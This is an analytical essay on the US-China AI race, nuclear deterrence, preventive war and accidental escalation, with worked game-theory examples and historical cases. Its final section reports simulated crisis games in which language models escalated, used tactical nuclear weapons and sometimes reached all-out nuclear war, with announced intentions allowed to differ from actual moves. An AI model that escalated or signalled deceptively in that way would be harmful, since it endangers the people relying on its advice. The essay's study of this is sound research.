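The *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, says the gap between the best American and Chinese models has "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. According to The Next Web (2026), that percentage comes from a leaderboard called Arena, where Anthropic's model scored 1,503 and one from the Chinese company ByteDance scored 1,464. Visitors to Arena compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The percentage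 is misleading because Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two scores is meaningful. A difference of 39 points implies that voters would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time.

The two findings are compatible. Arena measures whose answers people prefer, often on everyday questions, while Epoch's figure measures how long Chinese developers take to match American results on tests. The time lag is more useful for judging a race.

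Even a time lag depends on how one measures it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 points out that new models arrive in jumps, so comparing a model with the nearest one above or below it makes the lag look too long or too short. Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models, which anyone can download, give two different lags. Since January 2026, the best of these models have been four months behind the best closed models on average, and 8 points lower on the index. But at the index's recent rate of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months.

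Any country with enough chips can run open models, so how far those models lag behind the best ones also limits what a lead is worth. But none of these measures counts a country's chips, and they mostly miss systems that companies keep private.

### Whether AI will widen the gap

The best score on the index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. If AI were increasingly speeding up its own development, one might expect the line to curve upwards. The straight line is weak evidence against such a feedback loop, since progress may be getting harder while AI becomes more helpful, and equal gains in points need not represent equal amounts of research. But the index shows no sign so far that a feedback loop has begun to increase the leader's advantage.

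Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a sceptical argument from Brundage and Werner that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns. If so, catching up with the frontier is easier than advancing it. Better algorithms might overcome these diminishing returns, especially if each generation of AI found still better ones, but the gains from algorithms could diminish too.

Suppose the loop does start. America is seven months ahead when its AI begins to make research s times as fast, and China reaches the same point seven months later. In the meantime, American researchers do 7s months' worth of work at today's pace. If s is 10, that is 70 months, or nearly six years. The lead would grow from the original seven months by nine months for each month of faster research, so after two months it would be 25 months.

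China would still be only seven calendar months behind, however. Research as a whole is unlikely to go ten times faster just because the thinking does, since experiments have to wait for chips. If a quarter of the work keeps its old pace and the rest goes ten times faster, the overall speed is 1/(0.25 + 0.75/10), or about 3.1 times today's. Weapons development is slower still, because someone has to build and test the weapons. The table shows how the lead changes under these illustrative assumptions.

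| Case | Lead on the calendar | Overall speed | Worth in ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research at today's pace | 7 months | 1 | 7 months |
| All research ten times faster | 7 months | 10 | 70 months |
| A quarter of the research keeps its old pace | 7 months | 3.1 | 22 months |
| A weapon, with half the work in building and testing | 7 months | 1.8 | 13 months |
| The same weapon, if the rival steals the AI model after two months | 2 months | 1.8 | 4 months |

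It is realistic to assume that a rival could steal an AI model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five levels of cybersecurity, of which only the highest would keep out a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at level two or three in 2025, and thought it very unlikely that the companies could reach level four or five with a few months' work. A rival can also copy part of a model's ability by distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. This requires only ordinary access to the model.

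The calculation can also understate the lead, because it assumes that China follows the same path with similar resources. If China has far fewer chips, or has kept up mainly by following American models, its research will speed up less and the gap will keep growing. Stealing a model would not help China much if it lacked the chips to run many copies.

Aschenbrenner's low estimate of the lead in the Gulf War is 20 years. For a seven-month lead in AI to be worth that much, all of weapons development, including the factories, would have to run about 34 times as fast as it does now.

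### From research to weapons

The political scientists Ding and Dafoe doubt that any country will quickly turn AI into military dominance. Their argument, as reported by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, rests on the history of earlier general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, have uses throughout an economy. On this view, AI may bring important military gains, but strength will still depend mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Robotics has progressed comparatively slowly, so there is little reason to expect AI to produce weapons in such numbers soon.

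James Fearon, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, explains why an advance in AI takes time to become military power. Even if an AI system has a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, people still have to set up factories and production lines, which takes thousands of small decisions by people with different goals and knowledge. The armed forces then have to learn to use the swarm. Fearon suspects that the greatest military gains will go to whichever country reorganises its defence industry best, and that this will depend more on its government and society than on its AI.

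He also guesses that AI will help defenders more than attackers in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and weapons can find and hit them. But he allows for exceptions, such as that China might use better targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. So a country can lose something it cares about even when its rival's advantage is far from decisive.

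The best argument that a lead in AI could become decisive is about cost. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026), a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth. In his view, nuclear forces have been protected by the expense of countering them rather than by physics. Missile defence isn't worth building if it takes a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile, but it becomes worthwhile if the interceptor costs $100,000 and the rival's missile still costs $1 million.

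That example works only if the price of interceptors falls a hundredfold. Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall, which would only bring an interceptor down to the price of a missile.

Even a tenfold fall in costs would be hard to get from automating office work alone. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend roughly half to two-thirds of their money on research and administration. AI might largely automate that work, but even if it did all of it for nothing, costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, the companies would also have to cut what they spend on making and launching rockets by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale replies in part that suppliers' prices include a lot of office work too. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although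 its parts may cost only a few thousand. Large savings are plausible, but his forecast requires them throughout the supply chain.

Pimpale's argument also requires the rival's costs to stay at their old level. But a country seven months behind in AI would start making the same savings seven months later, and the projects he has in mind would take years. His argument is strongest if the gap in AI becomes much wider than it is today, or if the leader has far more chips and factories for putting its AI to use.

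### What AI would have to do to a nuclear arsenal

Horowitz (2026) expects the effect of AI on stability between nuclear powers to depend fundamentally on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed how AI might remove that capability. An attacker would have to destroy all the rival's weapons, stop its leaders from using them, or shoot down whatever they launched.

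Submarines are the hardest to destroy. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, from instruments that detect a steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field, and from satellites that scan the surface for a submarine's wake. Pimpale would add satellites with lasers, which he thinks could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. He concedes that satellites would give only temporary positions, so underwater drones would have to track the submarines.

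A country can protect its submarines by jamming enemy sensors, playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keeping its boats in guarded waters near home. Fearon relays a suggestion that America, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy could hunt them. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

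Trucks that carry missiles are a better target for AI. Russia and China move theirs between hiding places, and America probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. AI could search these quickly and narrow down where each truck might be, so an attacker would need fewer warheads to cover the area. But many of the countermeasures are cheap, including nets over roads, dummy trucks and faster driving. This weakens Pimpale's cost argument, which compares the attacker's spending with the price of new silos, because a defender can buy decoys instead. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the nuclear strategist Edward Geist thinks AI may even help deception more than detection.

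Cyberattacks on command systems are the most uncertain part. An attacker might find a flaw that nobody else knows about, but could not test an attack on the real network without seeming to start a war. Even a successful attack might only delay retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system meant to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and AI makes little difference there because the attacker's problem is reaching them rather than finding them.

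Missile defence must deal with hundreds of warheads and many more decoys in less than half an hour. Winter-Levy says America is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. A rival could also avoid missile defence by delivering nuclear weapons another way. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Fearon asks why a desperate enough country could not smuggle in small bombs the way criminals smuggle drugs.

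Pimpale's strongest point is that an attacker could combine these methods. Suppose a country has 100 launchers with one warhead each, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying any one of them. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. If the attacker can also shoot down nine out of ten surviving warheads, the chance that none gets through rises to 90 per cent. Defences too weak to stop a full attack could therefore make a first strike much more tempting.

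Still, the attacker would accept a one in ten chance of losing at least one city. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so if one escaped, about 20 warheads would get past the same defences. The attacker also could not know that its chances were really 99 per cent and nine in ten. Nobody can rehearse such a strike, and a trick that fooled the sensors once might fool them everywhere. Fearon does not see how even a very advanced AI could estimate the odds of an operation with thousands of untested steps. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly concludes that a large technological lead might make a disarming strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk.

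Most academics who study deterrence think it hardly matters whether an attacker can destroy 90 per cent of an arsenal, because the rest would be devastating. American policy has long put more weight on limiting the damage, because losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A government that thinks this way might make bolder threats if it could launch an imperfect first strike, even if it never meant to carry one out. Pimpale adds that accurate, low-yield warheads could reduce the deaths from a first strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands, which would remove one of the reasons for restraint.

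### Whether rivals would have time to respond

All the countermeasures take time, so Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether the leader turns AI into a military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. There is a precedent for slow adaptation. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But it never came close to being able to destroy them all at once.

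A rival would notice tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, or sensors spread across an ocean, and could start to respond while America was still building them. It might not notice if American computers became much better at reading images America already collected. The most worrying sudden change is therefore in software, which could let America find missile trucks with its existing satellites and destroy them with its existing warheads. Submarines would probably be safe for longer, because finding them would require new equipment at sea and in space.

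This gives countries that rely heavily on truck-mounted missiles more to fear. But *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, 2025) points out that America keeps a much larger share of its warheads on submarines than Russia or China does, so it would suffer most if submarines became easy to find.

Fear that a nuclear arsenal might become vulnerable could do harm even if none does. A government that doubts it could retaliate after a first strike may build more warheads, or let junior officers launch missiles without orders from the capital. Each step would make a first strike less likely to succeed, but would also raise the risk of an accidental launch. Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry especially about countries with fewer resources and less experience of managing nuclear weapons, such as India and Pakistan.

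### Ways around nuclear weapons

A leader in AI might try to dominate its rivals without disarming them. It could use economic pressure, cyberattacks or propaganda, and never do anything its rivals thought worth a nuclear war.

Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one. America, for example, has been unable to make North Korea give up its nuclear programme, even though North Korea has a tiny economy and far fewer weapons. On this reasoning, economic growth from AI would not let America dictate to China on anything China regarded as vital.

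The auction protects a country less well against a series of small losses. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that a leader could weaken its rival through steps too small to justify retaliation, or use persuasive AI to influence the rival's decision-makers. Fearon regards mass mind control as fanciful. He admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash leaders, but doubts that nuclear weapons would be among anyone's five biggest problems if one existed. Gradual pressure doesn't require such an AI and is probably the most plausible way for a lead in AI to become dominance, but its slowness gives the rival time to catch up.

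### What this means for the value of an agreement

In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Goldstein and Salib warn that if AGI undermines nuclear deterrence, everyone is in danger no matter who wins the race.

On present evidence, deterrence seems more likely to survive than to fail, at least while the leading countries are only months apart. If it does survive, cooperation is less risky, because a government that trusted a cheating rival might lose wealth, influence or a fight over Taiwan, but would probably keep its independence. Racing alone would also bring less reward. For both reasons, governments would need less trust in each other to agree to restraint. But with less danger of domination, they would also have less reason to accept the drawbacks of a complete halt. An agreement would mainly help by reducing accidents and the false belief that a rival was about to win.

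If AI could undermine deterrence only through large, visible projects, governments would have years to negotiate limits on interceptors and surveillance satellites as well as on AI itself. Pimpale doubts that the leading country would sign, since only the country behind would gain. That may be too pessimistic, because America has so many of its own warheads at sea.

An agreement would be most valuable, and hardest to keep, if AI advanced suddenly. Governments would need to have it in force before the jump, when the danger still seemed speculative. Even brief cheating would also matter more. If research ran ten times as fast, a project hidden for three months would make 30 months of ordinary progress, so inspectors would have to find it within weeks.

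## Whether states would attack to stop a rival's AI project

If AI advanced suddenly, a country falling behind might attack before any agreement had time to work. Opinions differ widely on how likely this is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and his co-authors, who expect rivals to act against each other's projects, at one extreme and RAND's researchers at the other. Both camps accept that a state may fight now to avoid being weak later, but they disagree about how large and fast the shift in power would be and what an attack would achieve.

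### Why a rising state's promises fail

War between rational governments is puzzling because it destroys things they could have shared. Suppose two states dispute something worth 10, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 1 in the fighting, whoever won. Each can expect 4 from a war, so both would do better under any peaceful split that gave each more than 4.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why states might fight even when both would prefer a peaceful deal. They may have private information about their strength and resolve, which they have an incentive to misrepresent, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal, which is known as the commitment problem. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both reasons to superintelligence. It treats the commitment problem as the more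 important one for AI and argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

A commitment problem can arise even if neither state is hiding anything. A declining state might be happy with a permanent even split, but its rival will be able to demand more once it is stronger, and no promise made today takes that ability away. Powell (2006) worried that "commitment problem" had become a catch-all label, so he looked for a mechanism common to Fearon's examples. He found the same one in preventive wars, in pre-emptive attacks by states that gain from striking first, and in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, for which he gives the example of Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis of 1938. In all three, power can shift so far and so fast that the side about to gain cannot compensate the other in advance.

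Giving up advanced chips weakens a country's bargaining position in the next dispute, as giving up Czechoslovakia did. An AI treaty could therefore create its own commitment problem if one side had to give up its advantage first.

### A worked example

Suppose a declining state and its rising rival dispute something worth 1 a year. Each year counts for 0.9 times as much as the year before, so the total value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.5. The winner would keep everything permanently, and the declining state would lose c from the fighting. War now is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − c = 5 − c to the declining state.

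The best it can hope for from peace is that its rival gives up the whole stake this year, which is worth 1. From next year, the rival will concede only as much as it must to avoid a war. If the declining state's chance of winning falls by d during the year, a war next year will be worth 5 − 10d − c. If that number is negative, the state won't fight and will get nothing. Attacking now pays if

5 − c > 1 + 0.9 × max(0, 5 − 10d − c)

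When c is 1, this is true once d is greater than about 0.067. The table gives the result for other costs.

| Cost of war (c) | Value of war now | Attack pays if the chance of winning falls within a year by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.056 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.078 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.089 |
| 4 or more | 1 or less | Never pays |

Moderate increases in the cost of war make little difference to whether the state attacks, because they also make war next year less attractive. But once the cost reaches 4, war is worth no more than one year of full concessions, and the state does not attack no matter how quickly it is declining.

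The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. Suppose war costs 1 and the state's chance of winning drops from 0.5 to 0.1 in one year. War is worth 4 to the state and peace at most 1, so it attacks. If the same drop takes eight years, the state's chance of winning falls by only 0.05 a year and it never attacks, because the annual fall needed to justify an attack rises as the state gets weaker. The break-even point is a decline that takes six years.

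If the shift in power takes eight years, the rival can prevent an attack by making concessions over that time. It has to give up 85 per cent of the stake in the first year and half of it in the eighth, and after that it can keep everything. If the shift takes one year, the rival cannot offer enough, because it has only one year's stake to give before it becomes strong enough to break any further promise.

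Slowing a shift in power can therefore prevent a war even if the shift still happens. This is encouraging for supporters of an agreement, but the declining state still ends up vulnerable to domination by its rival, only later. The slowdown also has to come with concessions. In the eight-year case, an even split in the first year would not be enough to prevent an attack. If America agreed to slow down but kept most of the gains from AI for itself, China might still have a reason to fight.

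The example assumes that a war settles the dispute for good, that both sides know the odds, that nobody chose the shift in power, and that the stronger state will take all it can. Governments that have considered attacking a nuclear programme could not rely on any of these assumptions.

### China in 1964

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, 2000) describes how the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 Kennedy asked his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested. American officials also studied air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan.

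Robert Johnson, a planner in the State Department, concluded in 1964 that a Chinese nuclear bomb would not matter enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack. That September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by America alone. China tested its first bomb the following month.

In the example's terms, the planner thought that d was small. America had thousands of nuclear weapons, while China would have a few, and no missiles that could reach most of the United States until the early 1980s. The advisers also had poor information. Less than two months before the test, an official intelligence estimate predicted that it would come after the end of the year. Analysts expected a plutonium bomb, but China had built one from uranium.

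### Osirak and its effects

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started running. Iraq was busy fighting Iran and had no nuclear weapons, so Israel had little reason to fear retaliation. Foreign governments condemned the attack but did not punish Israel heavily.

*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) uses Iraqi sources to study the effects of Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. It finds that the attack led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme, but also forced it to use a slower and more difficult method. The programme was very inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped the programme.

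Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor gained it time, but left Iraq more determined and harder to watch. Bombing a data centre would probably also delay a project rather than end it. Suppose a state expects its yearly share of the stake to fall from 0.5 to 0.1. Each year of delay saves it 0.4, so if it would lose 1 by attacking, the attack has to delay the project by almost three years to be worthwhile. The six-month delay that Delaney used in his estimate of Chinese sabotage would be worth only about 0.2, which might justify covert sabotage but hardly a war.

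### Programmes that nobody attacked

Osirak is famous partly because such attacks are rare. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. But the Soviet Union considered attacking China's programme in 1969 and India considered attacking Pakistan's in the 1980s, and neither did. America held back even between 1945 and 1949, when it had a nuclear monopoly to protect. It had few bombs at first, the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe, and American intelligence thought the Soviet bomb was probably years away.

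In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied cases from 1941 to 2000. They found that states were more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or consider doing so, if they had fought the other country before, if that country was highly autocratic, and if the two had divergent foreign policy interests. From Washington's point of view, China fits all three. But the attacked states in their study did not have nuclear weapons, and neither did Syria or Iran, so an attack on AI projects in China or the United States, which are both nuclear powers, would have no close precedent.

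North Korea is the best comparison for an agreement on AI. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor site at Yongbyon but feared a war that could devastate Seoul. It then signed an agreement that froze North Korea's plutonium production for about eight years. North Korea worked on uranium enrichment in secret and tested a bomb in 2006. The agreement removed the immediate reason to attack but only delayed the shift in power. It is hard to say how much the agreement did to prevent an attack, because fear for Seoul might have been enough.

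### When a rival can build in secret

States choose whether to start a nuclear programme or an AI project. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) adds this choice to the theory of preventive war. If everyone could see whether a state was building a decisive weapon, the threat of attack would deter it from starting, and there would be no war. But if a state might build the weapon in secret and reveal it once it is too late to respond, its rival may attack without firm evidence, and may attack a state that is building nothing. Debs and Monteiro explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 this way.

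They also find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against innocent targets. If better cyberweapons made it easy to disable a data centre, governments might use them on weaker evidence. Inspections that reliably showed when a rival was not building a dangerous system could prevent mistaken attacks, even if they never caught anyone cheating.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on the history of nuclear proliferation, acknowledges that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to attack especially strong. But uncertainty could also make leaders more cautious, discouraging them from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or how close the danger is. American leaders held off on attacking China in 1964 but invaded Iraq in 2003, though they were uncertain both times.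 The difference may have had less to do with what they knew than with the risk of fighting China and their confidence that they could defeat Iraq.

### RAND's conditions for an attack

Burdette and Demelash's study for RAND, which now has the title *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, goes through three scenarios for preventive military action. Jack Clark of Anthropic quotes it at length in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (2025). It uses four variables:

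- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
- how well different ways of preventing it would work
- what each of these would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, including the prospect that it will make excessive demands once it is stronger.

The first three correspond roughly to d, the attacker's chance of winning, and c. An attack is more likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and more likely still if they expect these changes to come quickly and the first country to keep its advantage. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, leaders are more likely to feel they have time to catch up.

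The worked example suggests why RAND thinks that a war, though unlikely, is more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A strong state has more to gain from fighting before its strength fades. If war costs 1, a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning should attack if that chance is going to fall by more than about 3.3 percentage points in a year, which is half the threshold for a state with a 50 per cent chance. The cost of war would have to reach 7, instead of 4, to rule out an attack altogether.

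A state that already has AGI also knows that AGI is possible, while a state that attacks to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly between 1945 and 1949, which is evidence that a leading state might hold back, though that monopoly was far from decisive. If RAND is right, advocates of staying ahead have to worry both about an attack by China and about American leaders who, after winning the race, might be tempted to attack anyone about to catch up.

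Like Frelinger and Mueller, the study favours resilience through dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. In the example, cutting the attacker's chance of success from 50 to 20 per cent has the same effect as raising the cost of war from 1 to 4, and either change alone would make an attack pointless.

War with a nuclear power could cost far more than 4. Suppose a limited attack costs 1 and a nuclear war would cost another 20, twice the value of the whole stake. A 15 per cent chance of nuclear war then raises the average cost of attacking to 4. If a nuclear war would cost another 100, a 3 per cent chance is enough. The risk of nuclear war is the best argument for RAND's low estimate, as long as AI cannot disarm nuclear forces and leaders do not convince themselves that the attack will stay limited.

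### What leaders believe about AI

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also doubt that preventive war is likely. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because it is still only a theoretical possibility. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's project, and they find it hard to imagine America or China going to war with a nuclear-armed state over an activity that looks harmless.

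Rendall and colleagues are less confident about what would happen if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and either it or China might take that risk to avoid another state's domination. War may also be more likely to begin in some way other than an attack on the Chinese mainland. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan, with its chip factories, more likely to turn into a war. The historical cases are of little help in judging this danger, because none of those nuclear programmes depended on a territory that two great powers were already prepared to fight over.

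Chinese leaders may currently worry less about superintelligence than American advocates of racing assume. Delaney notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in America seem to doubt that today's language models can grow into superintelligence. But Chinese leaders may not distinguish between an American company's success and the American government's. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest quote. A breakthrough at a private American laboratory might therefore alarm Chinese leaders even if the American government had no plan to use it.

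If peace depends on leaders' disbelief, warnings about AI could make war more likely. Clark calls this a trap for people who work on AI policy, because leaving leaders uninformed also seems crazy. Rendall and colleagues point out that the same complacency leads governments to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. Supporters of a treaty have to persuade leaders to take superintelligence seriously, but a leader convinced only that it would be decisive has a reason to attack a rival's project and press on with his own. If he also believes that nobody could control it, he has a reason to stop his own project too, which makes an agreement possible.

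American researchers have begun to discuss the question openly. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that policymakers rehearse deciding when and how to intervene against a Chinese AGI project, and that America prepare to steal or copy the technology if China gets it first. In six exercises for RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played advisers to an American president who learns that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. This interest doesn't make an attack likely, since governments routinely study attacks they never carry out, as America did in 1963 and 1964 when it considered striking China's nuclear programme. But if Beijing believed that Washington was preparing to attack its data centres, it would have more reason to hide them.

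In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The attack is evidence that data centres are vulnerable in a war, but the conflict did not begin over AI, so the attack is not evidence that a state would start a war to destroy them.

Preventive war is also only one way AI could lead to fighting. *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article by Burdette, Mueller and two other RAND researchers, lists others. For example, leaders may see new opportunities for aggression because AI has made their country stronger. An agreement that ruled out preventive attacks would not remove that danger.

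### Whether a leader could reassure its rival

The worked example assumes that the stronger state will take everything it can. Patell and Guest ask how America could convince its rivals that it would not use advanced AI to threaten their survival. They call this a strategy of restraint. It differs from the mutual restraint that treaty supporters want, because America would still build the technology.

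A rival can prevent an attack without fully reassuring the declining state. In one example, the declining state's chance of winning a war falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in one year, and fighting reduces its payoff by 1. Attacking now is worth 4 to the declining state. Peace is worth at most 1 if the rival will take everything from next year, and up to 5.5 if the rival will leave it half of the stake. Attacking is therefore better than peace only if the chance that the rival takes everything is above one in three.

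Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt three things: whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether America is about to get one, and whether America would use it to threaten other countries' survival. If the rival thinks each of these is 60 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is about 22 per cent and it should wait. At 70 per cent each, the chance is 34 per cent and an attack is just worthwhile. A small change in the rival's estimates can therefore decide whether it attacks. The rival may also expect America's advantage to be temporary, in which case America only has to show restraint until the rival catches up.

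It is hard to find a signal of peaceful intent that an aggressive government would not also send. If a decisive advantage is valuable enough, such a government will act with restraint until it has one. Patell and Guest consider public promises, which work because leaders suffer politically for breaking them. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if America gained by it. Financial penalties have a similar weakness, because a sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer.

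Even if a president's promise is sincere, he may break it once he has overwhelming power, or a later president may. Patell and Guest therefore also look for steps that would make it difficult or impossible for America to threaten its rivals' survival, though some need technology that does not exist. They think reassuring rivals is very difficult if everyone is certain that America will get a decisive advantage, but more feasible if rivals have realistic doubts.

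A verified limit on what either side could build would depend less on the intentions of whoever was in office. It would protect China even from an aggressive American president, as long as he kept to it or, if he abandoned it, could not build a decisive system before China responded.

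## Whether hotlines and rules prevent escalation nobody intended

A limit on what either country could build in future would not affect the AI that armed forces and companies already use. A fault in one of these systems could start a crisis between governments that do not want to fight. The usual remedies are hotlines, which let officials explain what happened, and rules that keep people in charge of the most dangerous decisions. Nuclear powers have used both for decades, with mixed results.

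### How a fault could become a crisis

Commanders may act on bad information from an AI system, which CSET calls inadvertent escalation. Older computers caused the same problem. In November 1979, a training exercise got into the live warning system, and screens at America's air defence headquarters showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites directly, found nothing, and ended the alert within minutes.

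People are more likely to believe a false alarm in a crisis. Suppose an AI warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, an alarm has only a 1 per cent chance of being real, and officers will rightly look for a fault. If leaders in a crisis put the daily chance at 1 in 100, the same alarm seems 91 per cent likely to be real. But AI systems learn from past data, and a crisis may produce activity that is missing from that data. If this raises the false alarm rate to one day in 50, the alarm is only 33 per cent likely to be real.

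Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, write that today's AI could worsen leaders' blind spots and overwhelm leaders with information. CSET recommends using AI only for narrow questions that suit it and leaving people to judge an enemy's intentions. It also wants senior leaders to help test the systems they will rely on, so that they can recognise failures.

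Machines may also act faster than anyone can review their decisions. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* describes a chain reaction in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates. But if AI cuts the time needed to assess a warning from eight minutes to two, leaders gain six minutes to think, provided they don't respond sooner instead.

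CSET warns that a government that finds an intruder in one of its military AI systems may also escalate on purpose. It cannot tell whether the intruder came to spy or to prepare for an attack, and it has a strong reason not to ask its rival, because asking would reveal that its forces might be vulnerable.

Finally, an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, might cause an accident that a government mistakes for an attack by the state the agent came from. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University have warned about this in proposals reported in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. If an agent interfered with a country's nuclear command network, its government might have only minutes to decide whether a rival had ordered the interference. A mistake could be disastrous, because the United States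 has said it might answer a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

### Language models in crisis games

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). But language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are coming into use in defence work and could shape the advice leaders receive, so researchers have studied how these models behave in simulated crises.

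In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had several language models play invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now out of date. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a game about a US-China crisis.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. Both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, they announced an intended action and then chose an actual one, which did not have to match. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the game occasionally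 replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one without the opponent's knowledge.

The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level or went beyond it.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

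Each model made 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself, so the bottom row represents one game for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Gemini chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. An accident early in either game would probably have done much less damage, which is a reason to settle a crisis before either side has escalated far.

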